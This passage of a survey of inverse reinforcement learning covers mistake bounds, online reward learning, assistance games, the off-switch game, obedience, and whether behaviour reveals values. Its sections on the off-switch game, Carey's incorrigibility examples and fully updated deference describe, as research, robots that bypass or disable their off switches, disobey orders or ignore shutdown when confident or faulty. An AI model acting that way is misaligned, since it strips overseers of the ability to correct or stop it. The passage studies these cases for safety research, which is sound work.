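1. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of rewards, that contains every candidate still possible. Its centre is c.
2. For each new task, it proposes the policy that would be optimal if θ\* were equal to c.
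3. If the person accepts the policy, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
4. If the person objects and demonstrates a policy with time shares x\*, the learner cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre. It keeps the candidates θ for which (θ − c)·(x\* − x) is at least 0 and draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them.

The cut never discards the true reward. A mistake means that the demonstrated policy is better by more than ε under the true reward, so (θ\* + R)·(x\* − x) > ε. The learner proposed its own policy because it was the best one under c, so (c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

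(θ\* − c)·(x\* − x) > ε

which puts θ\* in the half that the learner keeps.

Each cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown rewards. The learner also never discards a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ\* in every state, so the volume cannot shrink for ever. Comparing the initial volume with the smallest possible one gives

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

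With 10 unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks the machine performs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the number of unknowns, d, is the number of features, and the limit does not depend on the number of states.

Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε), which is lower than the upper bound by roughly a factor of d. The adversary asks about one unknown at a time and sets the task reward so that the learner's remaining uncertainty is centred on the point of indifference. The learner then has about an even chance of being wrong, and each answer only halves the uncertainty.

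They also examined a case in between, where the environment is fixed but the learner chooses the task rewards. If every policy leads to the same time shares, all behaviour is equally good and reveals nothing about θ\*. The more the available policies differ in every direction of the reward space, the more precisely the learner can identify θ\*.

Real people demonstrate single trajectories, not complete policies. Amin and colleagues have the person take over from the state where the machine erred, because a demonstration started afresh might never reach that state. The learner averages a batch of these corrections before making each cut, and the upper bound on mistakes then grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

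Amin and colleagues present the model as a response to reward misspecification, the danger that a designer's reward omits something people care about. They note that earlier articles on the subject mostly discussed broad ethical concerns and possible research directions, while theirs offers algorithms with proofs. The paper's main contribution to safety is the idea that a machine can carry what it learned about a person's lasting concerns from one task to the next.

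The guarantee limits how many mistakes the machine makes but not how harmful each one is. A learner that damages a neighbour's car and one that parks slightly crooked have each made one mistake. When the person judges complete proposals, they may be able to stop a bad one before the machine acts, but in the version with trajectories, the machine has already acted by the time anyone corrects it. The person must also notice every serious failure. Amin and colleagues reply that a suboptimal policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for harms that are slow or hidden.

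### Updating the estimate as behaviour arrives

An online learner that only watches has the same evidence at any moment as a batch learner given the recording so far, so the same rewards remain feasible for both. Processing observations as they arrive can still save memory and computing time, and can let the estimate follow a person whose goals change.

Arora and colleagues trace the approach to a 2010 method by Jin and colleagues, which adjusted Ng and Russell's reward estimate after each observed action. The method of Li and Burdick also updates after every action, and works with rewards that are not linear in their parameters. It predicts the demonstrator's next action from the current parameters θ, using the soft-optimal rule, and then changes θ to make the action it actually saw more likely:

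θ ← θ + α∇L, where ∇L = β [∇Q(s, â) − Σ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)]

Here â is the observed action, α is the step size, and the sum runs over all actions. The bracket compares the effect of θ on the value of the observed action with its expected effect over all actions.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen knows that sweeping costs 1 and currently estimates that a clean step is also worth 1. With β = 2, it expects the person to sweep a dirty floor 73 per cent of the time. An update with step size 0.1 raises the estimate to 1.04 if the person sweeps and lowers it to 0.89 if the person waits. Waiting moves the estimate further because it is less expected. If the estimate is right, the increases and decreases cancel out on average.

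The difficulty is in calculating ∇Q. The best Q-values contain a maximum over later actions, and a maximum has no derivative at the points where the best action switches. Li and Burdick replace it with a smooth function such as (1/k) log Σ exp(kQ(s, a)), which approaches the true maximum as k grows. Differentiating the smoothed Bellman equations gives

∇Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [∇r(s′) + γ∇V(s′)]

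∇V(s) = Σ w(a) ∇Q(s, a), with w(a) proportional to exp(kQ(s, a))

These equations have the same form as the equations for the values, with the reward attached to the next state. A computer can therefore solve them the same way, starting from arbitrary gradients and applying the equations repeatedly until the gradients converge. Li and Burdick call this method Bellman gradient iteration.

The method stores only the latest observation and the current parameters, but it solves the decision problem again after every action. It is only guaranteed to approach a local optimum. In their main tests, Li and Burdick ran it from 30 random starting points at once and reported the estimate with the highest likelihood. On two simulated grids, the correlation between estimated and true rewards rose over 150,000 observations. In a simulated home, a cleaning robot learned from 5,000 of a person's movements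 and used less energy than one that cleaned everywhere equally. That test assumed that dirt collects in each place in proportion to the person's reward for being there. Li and Burdick give changing preferences as a reason for learning online, but the rewards in their grid tests stayed fixed, so those tests don't show how well the method adapts to changes.

Other methods update less often. *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2017) forecasts what the wearer of a body camera will do next. According to Arora and colleagues, the method updates its reward only after the wearer reaches a goal. It compares the features of the wearer's behaviour with those expected under the current reward, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to narrow the gap. It has no stopping rule, because a person's daily activities have no natural end.

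Liu and Zhu's in-trajectory method (2024) updates sooner, which matters if the learner must respond while the demonstrator is still acting. Its bound on accumulated loss means the running estimates fit the observed actions well overall, but a wrong reward that predicts the same actions would also satisfy the bound.

### Incremental learning and the patrol test

Arora and colleagues intended their framework of successive sessions as a common definition for online methods. The sessions continue indefinitely or stop when the likelihood of the data no longer changes much.

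Their own method extends maximum entropy IRL to demonstrations that are partly hidden from view. The learner fills in the hidden parts by averaging over what the demonstrator probably did, given the current weights, then refits the weights and repeats. To avoid reprocessing old data, it keeps only the average feature counts and the number of trajectories behind them. If n old trajectories have average counts φ_old and m new ones have φ_new, the updated average is

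φ = (n φ_old + m φ_new) / (n + m)

Each session also starts its search from the previous weights, which are usually close to the new solution.

The paper proves that a new session never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, provided that the old data greatly outnumber the new. It also bounds the gap between the log-likelihood under the learned weights and under the true ones. With K features, n fully visible trajectories and discount γ, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where

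δ = 2K exp(−nε²(1 − γ)² / 2K²)

For six features, γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires nearly four million trajectories. A learner would need far less data in practice. More importantly, the guarantee concerns how well the learned reward explains the data, and two different rewards can explain the data equally well.

The patrol experiment tested whether speed was useful in practice. The watching robot had to slip past two guards in a hallway, each able to see three grid cells ahead. The incremental method was slightly less accurate than the batch method at first, but up to four times as fast. When the robot could see the whole hallway, the incremental method succeeded in about 65 per cent of runs. The batch method never exceeded 40 per cent, however much of the hallway the robot could see.

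Missed deadlines explain only part of the difference. The batch method ran out of time in more than half of the runs with low visibility, but in only 10 per cent of those with full visibility. That 10 per cent is too small to account for a gap of 25 percentage points, and according to the paper, other factors also play a role.

### Real-time control and the need for varied data

Control engineers study the same problem for machines that move continuously, such as aircraft and robot arms. Rushikesh Kamalapurkar's group at Oklahoma State University developed methods that estimate a machine's cost function, the negative of its reward function, while the machine is running. Their work shows why a longer recording doesn't always provide more information.

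Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*, start from the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. If x is the state of the machine, u its control input, f(x, u) its rate of change, r the cost and V the total future cost, then at every moment of optimal behaviour

∇V(x)·f(x, u) + r(x, u) = 0

These methods write the value function V and the reward function r as weighted sums of known functions, with unknown weights. Each observed pair of state x and control u then gives one linear equation in the weights. The learner needs at least as many independent equations as there are unknown weights.

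Most controllers are designed to bring an error to zero, and good ones do so quickly. Once an autopilot has settled on its course, the error and the correction are both zero, and each new observation adds only the equation 0 = 0. All the useful data come from the brief period before the controller settles, when the learner may still have a poor model of the dynamics, which makes its equations inaccurate.

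In the group's simulation, the observed machine followed a moving target. Its cost per unit of time was e₁² + e₂² + 10μ², where e₁ is its position error, e₂ its velocity error and μ its corrective input. By the time the learner had discarded the data based on poor estimates of the dynamics, the errors were close to zero, so the estimated weights hardly moved from their starting values.

The group's solution is to learn the machine's control rule as well, which in this case is μ = −0.092e₁ − 0.230e₂. The learner then calculates what the machine would do in randomly chosen states that the machine isn't in, and uses these artificial observations to estimate the cost. With this addition, the estimates converged to the true weights. In the group's earlier work, the learner had to know the demonstrator's control rule or be able to ask about it.

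Self and colleagues call these calculations queries, but the learner runs them on its own model rather than on the machine. They provide no new evidence about the machine, but they let the learner keep using the information from the early movements. The method recovers the cost because the cost's form is restricted. The overall scale of a cost never affects behaviour, so the learner can fix the weight on μ² at 10, and two observed coefficients then determine the two remaining weights. If the cost could also include a term 2q·e₁e₂, every value of q between −1 and 1 would produce exactly the same control rule, so no recording of this machine, however varied, could distinguish between those costs.

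*Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar, 2020) deals with an outside force, such as wind, that pushes the observed machine off its best path. A learner that assumed this path was the best one would infer the wrong cost function. The paper assumes that the learner is near the other machine, is of similar size and feels the same force. The learner can then estimate the force from its own unexpected movements and allow for it when modelling the other machine. It replaces an old data point with a new one only if the swap makes the stored set clearly more informative, so a long stretch of uneventful observations doesn't displace a few useful ones.

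### Neural-network rewards

The online methods of Arora's and Kamalapurkar's groups need a designer to choose the reward's features. Researchers working on offline methods had already replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks, but their training methods processed large batches of trajectories many times. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Potter and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to data that arrive one observation at a time.

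The obstacle is the normalising term in maximum entropy IRL, which involves the logarithm of an average over many sampled trajectories. A learner can't split a logarithm of an average into separate contributions and process them in turn. Ghanem and colleagues replace the objective with an upper bound that is a plain sum. For each observation, the learner subtracts the cost of a sample from its own policy from the cost of the demonstrator's behaviour. It then updates the parameters of the cost network:

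θ ← θ − P [∇c(demonstrator) − ∇c(learner)]

Each step lowers the estimated cost of the demonstrator's behaviour and raises that of the learner's current behaviour. The matrix P comes from the second derivatives of the cost and sets the size of each step, as in a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. The learner also updates its policy after each observation.

Ghanem and colleagues compared the method with four others on simulated control tasks, scoring each by its average true reward over training. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, it averaged 4,862, against 1,806 for the best of the four, although results varied widely between runs. On Cart-Pole, a balancing task, it led narrowly, 149 to 142. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rival method SQIL did better, 257 to 221. Averaging over training favours methods that learn quickly, as this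 one was designed to do. Each task used a single demonstrator trajectory, replayed in every episode, so the experiments did not involve a demonstrator whose behaviour kept changing.

The paper's other test was adversarial. A radar moved through three-dimensional space to measure a target's position as precisely as possible, and the target tried to infer the radar's objective from its movements. A policy trained on the inferred objective scored 925 on the radar's true objective, compared with 423 for the best rival method. The target flew at constant velocity, so it never manoeuvred to see how the radar would respond.

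## 2016 to 2018: the person and the machine as players in one game

In the online methods described so far, the learner could ask, experiment or watch, but the demonstrator's choices depended only on the demonstrator's reward. A person who knows that a robot is watching, and will later help, has a reason to behave differently. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model in which each side takes the other into account. Their larger aim was to find out how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

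### The case for a machine that is unsure of its objective

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) considers it a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, a practice he calls the standard model of AI. A fixed objective works for Go, where the rules define winning, but elsewhere the designer has to write down the right reward, which is seldom possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is therefore to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

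The owner of such a robot can switch it off, but a more capable machine may be harder to switch off. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* takes up Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. If the machine is certain of its objective, the owner's attempt to stop it is only an obstacle and gives it no information about what it should do.

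Russell proposes three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from human choices. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because correction is evidence about the values it is trying to realise.

AI researchers had mostly ignored uncertainty about rewards. For many problems this did no harm, because uncertainty changes the best behaviour only when the machine can still learn more about the reward. Suppose a kitchen robot thinks that each time step with a clean floor is worth either 1 or 0.2 to the person, with equal probability, and that each time step of sweeping gives a reward of −1. If no more evidence will arrive, the robot should act as if a clean step were worth the average, 0.6, and sweep. If it can first see what the person chooses, it can avoid sweeping for someone who would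 rather leave the floor dirty.

Russell also gives practical reasons for optimism. Books and films contain a vast record of what people do and how others react. Companies also have a commercial interest in robots that understand their customers, and Russell's example is that a single robot that cooked the family cat could ruin the industry. He acknowledges that people are inconsistent and disagree with one another, and that some are malicious, and presents the approach as a first step towards a solution.

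### From hidden goals to assistance games

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already formalised a helper that doesn't know what its user wants. In its hidden-goal MDP, the user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the two take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and the user's actions but not the goal, and tries to maximise the user's total reward.

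Finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable outcome, so the problem probably has no efficient general solution. Fern and colleagues therefore used approximations. Their assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments and in a tool that offered shortcuts to computer folders.

The user in this model follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and the goal. It need not be a good policy, but it never changes to help the assistant understand. The Berkeley group made the user a second decision-maker. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and many researchers now call it an assistance game. It consists of:

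- a set of world states, which both players see;
- a set of actions aᴴ for the person and a set of actions aᴿ for the robot;
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ;
- a reward r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random state and a random value of θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other has done. Both try to maximise the same expected total discounted reward.

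An assistance game changes IRL in two ways. First, the robot's objective is always the person's reward, so a robot that watches someone make coffee learns to make coffee for that person. An ordinary IRL system might instead conclude that coffee is good and try to get some for itself. Second, it can be worth the person's time to explain and show things to the robot, because the person benefits when the robot knows more. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot likewise has a reason to ask questions, so neither teaching nor learning has to be added as a separate goal.

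### Reducing two players to one

Cooperative games with private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the only private information is θ, which never changes.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule of the form "if your reward parameter is θ₁, do this; if it is θ₂, do that". The person applies the rule, and the coordinator uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each θ after seeing the resulting action. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. With |S| world states and |Θ| reward parameters,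 the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

A kitchen with two states and ten possible rewards gives 20 hidden states, which is manageable, but the coordinator has many more rules to choose from. If the person has two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules at every step, and each additional possible reward doubles that number. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

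A more basic limitation is that real people don't take instructions from a coordinator. The theorem describes the best two players could do if they agreed on a joint plan beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human half of the plan, and they leave open how the two sides would come to understand each other.

### Why the best demonstration may look like a mistake

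Most earlier IRL methods assumed that demonstrators act as if no robot were present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is sometimes the wrong way to demonstrate, even to a robot that expects it.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot assumes that the person maximises the value of their own two items, so it takes two staples to mean that θ is below 0.5, and one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5.

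Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person should give up 0.02 to send the more useful signal. In general, making one of each gives a total of 51, and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, one of each stops being better when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. The average benefit in this example is small because only people who are close to indifferent need to change what they do. If every θ is equally likely, teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3.

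Given the theorem, a robot designer should expect experienced users to violate the standard IRL assumption on purpose. A robot that relies on that assumption would then misinterpret their demonstrations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a related limit on inference. If every action that suits one goal also suits another, a robot that assumes people act as if they were alone can never become confident of the first goal.

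Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid. For the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot. The robot then started again in a random place and acted alone, using a reward that it had inferred with maximum entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of features, each centred on a point of the map. One kind of demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the trajectory τ that maximised

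θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature total of the trajectory, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be understood.

On a map with two areas of high reward, the first demonstrator went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The second demonstrator visited both. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better with the second demonstrator on all three measures: the reward it lost by acting on its estimate, the error in the estimated reward, and the error in the behaviour it predicted. The differences were statistically significant (F above 962 and p below 0.0001 on every measure). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

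Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately reliable behaviour. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, many different rewards predicted the same path. But both teacher and learner were programs, and the teacher knew how the learner would interpret its actions. The experiment therefore measures how much good teaching can help, not whether ordinary users would teach this way.

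### The off-switch game

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues adjusted a machine's objective to offset the value it would lose by being switched off. This was the best-known earlier formal attempt to make a machine accept shutdown, but at best it made the machine indifferent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would prefer to leave the switch working.

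The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the person, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the kitchen robot is deciding whether to wax the floor. It assigns probability 0.7 to the person liking this (U = 4) and 0.3 to the person hating it (U = −6). Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, the person allows the good waxing and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative, which here is acting at once, so it equals 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8.

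If π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed, the incentive is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person never errs, Δ cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. This is because free and reliable information can improve a decision but never worsen it.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever their preference about wax. With the original belief, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which falls below 1.0 once e exceeds 39 per cent.

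| Robot's probability that the person wants the floor waxed | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 0 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 0 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will bypass a person who is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect person, and will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. In the first row, the robot switches itself off if the person makes too many errors.

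Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the case where the robot's belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The factor π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value, U, rises. The first term is what the robot gains because people press the switch for a reason. A "correction" occurs when the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The incentive to defer rises with uncertainty and falls when the person's choices bear little relation to U.

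Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations where the robot received a noisy estimate of the customer's preference, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real noise. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

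The game has a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Even a rational person's choice is less useful if the robot has information that the person lacks. A person may sensibly but mistakenly refuse the wax if only the robot has read on the tin that it isn't slippery. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that in such cases a robot may have an incentive to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational.

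### Obedience as a temporary stage

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens as the robot learns. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot infers the person's reward from the orders.

If the person always gives the best order, the optimal robot always obeys. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on the mean of its posterior earns at least as much reward as an obedient one. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows an order only when the order is optimal. A more erratic person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn. In these models, the robot stops deferring once it can predict the right action better than the person can choose it.

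All this assumes that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which each order was a choice among ten actions, and they varied how many of the relevant features the robot could represent. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed blind obedience.

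For example, suppose the kitchen robot's model includes cleanliness and effort but not noise. The person orders it to sweep by day and to leave the floor alone at night, when a baby is asleep. No weights on the robot's two features can justify both orders, so it attributes some of them to human error and may start sweeping at midnight. If its model instead has more features than it needs, the robot can find a reward that explains almost any order, so it is less likely to treat an order as a mistake.

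Milli and colleagues recommend replacing the full posterior with a simpler estimate that ignores the prior and picks the reward that makes the person's orders most probable. A robot using this estimate follows the person's first order whenever some reward in its model would justify that order. The assumed reliability β doesn't affect the robot's actions, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated reward.

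The robot can use the first property to check its own model. It obeys for a trial period (ten orders in the simulation) and fits a reward to each order separately. If an order is often not the best action under the reward fitted to it, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

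### When the programmer has made a mistake

People want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked whether a robot that learns values would still obey the switch if its code contained an error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, supported the work.

In Carey's example, a plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot computes the plan's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both more than the alternative, so the faulty robot chooses the plan whatever the person says. With probability 0.05, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the plan is worth −50 to the person, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. No other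 outcome is worth more than 2, so no instructions from the person can bring the expected total above zero.

A shutdown button doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0, which is less than either 2 or 54, so the faulty robot attributes any press to human error. The robot is uncertain, as the Berkeley argument requires, but it assigns no probability to the plan being harmful. The off-switch theorem guarantees a positive incentive to defer only if that probability is above zero.

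If the programmer instead hard-codes obedience to the button, the person can order the safe alternative and then, if the robot ignores this, order a shutdown. That strategy is worth 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The advantage disappears if the faulty robot can take a route on which the person never gets the chance to press the button. Carey tried two remedies:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robot shut down too, so the person gains nothing.
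- A payment equal to whatever the robot would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed detects only some errors. Carey describes a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order correctly during the trial, so it passes, and then performs the bad action forever. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a design was feasible within the assistance-game framework but did not supply one.

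### Replies and a remaining dispute

Carey's examples don't refute the off-switch theorem, because they break its assumption that the robot's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named model errors as a subject for later work. When Russell restated the results in 2022, he claimed that an assistance-game robot has non-negative value for people if its prior meets certain assumptions. The disagreement is about how often those assumptions would hold in a machine that people urgently needed to switch off. Carey's case is stronger here, because a faulty prior or reward model is one of the likelier reasons people would need to switch a robot off.

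Others have defended a weaker form of deference. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* agrees that the formal results are highly sensitive to their assumptions, but suggests treating a machine's willingness to accept correction, or corrigibility, as a matter of degree. A robot that usually asks when it is unsure might still avoid the worst outcomes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of the original argument: when the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

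MIRI later raised a broader objection, which it called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to consult them. This may do no harm if it has learned the right values, but a machine with a flawed model can become just as confident of the wrong ones. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour people like best, so it has a reason to ask about that, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

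## From 2015: whether behaviour reveals values without a model of human error

A robot in an assistance game learns what a person wants from what the person does, so it needs a rule that connects the two. Most methods described so far used the soft-optimal rule, which treats mistakes as random. But real mistakes are often systematic, as when people put off work they care about or act on false beliefs. From 2015, several researchers asked whether a learner could infer what a person wants without a correct model of such errors and, if not, where that model would come from.

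### Unlimited data would not be enough

In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed what he called the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This removes the problems of sample size and exploration that earlier work focused on, but Christiano still considered the problem wide open.

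He argues that predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, gives no guidance here. A perfectly accurate model of a chess player predicts every blunder, so a machine that follows its predictions plays exactly as well as the player. To do better on the player's behalf, the machine must know which losing moves were mistakes and which were deliberate, as when a parent lets a child win. The table lists the moves but doesn't mark the mistakes. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error "the main affair".

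Christiano still thought goal inference was a promising approach to AI safety. He accepted that it works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is about right. He doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also didn't expect cognitive science to solve the problem, because he thought the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

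### What a wrong model infers

Jacob Steinhardt and Evans (2017) described how a wrong model can mislead a learner. If the model includes an action that was unavailable to a person, the learner may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which such errors sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inference. The model can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew will infer that they like walking.

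Steinhardt and Evans simulated a third case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One learner modelled her as rational apart from random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did the work on the ninth day, it attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of the task's value returned to roughly its starting value. Another learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

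More data of the same kind may not expose the error. A person might spend 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 per cent, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would bring it below 99. A learner that selects for accuracy would then choose the model with the wrong values.

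### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The learner knows the environment and the complete policy π, and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

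Suppose a woman makes tea every morning, leaves it on the counter and drinks it cold. At least six pairs fit this routine.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but forgets the cup | Hot tea is good | Remind her while the tea is hot |
| Fully rational | Cold tea is good | Let the tea cool |
| The negative of the first planner | Hot tea is bad | Keep hot tea away from her |
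| Ignores the reward and follows her routine | Everything is worth 0 | Anything |
| Takes the action that pays most at once | Each step of her routine pays 1, anything else 0 | Repeat the routine |
| Takes the action that pays least at once | Each step of her routine pays −1, anything else 0 | Anything but the routine |

Wider observation could rule out the taste for cold tea, for example if she reheats the cup whenever she notices it. It can never rule out the last four pairs, because anyone can rebuild them to fit her complete policy, whatever it is. The negative of a planner does with each reward what the original would do with the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

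(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the negated pair predicts exactly the same actions as the intended one. Experiments in many environments, which Amin and Singh used to narrow down an optimal agent's reward, cannot remove this ambiguity, because both pairs make the same predictions in every one.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalises the point by showing that, for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. One such planner ignores its input and always returns the policy. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore excludes no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is a reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. For example, in a single choice between two actions with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest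 possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

Machine learning usually escapes such theorems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument that it fails here has three steps:

1. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if one adds a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
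2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. Hence K(such a pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are small constants.
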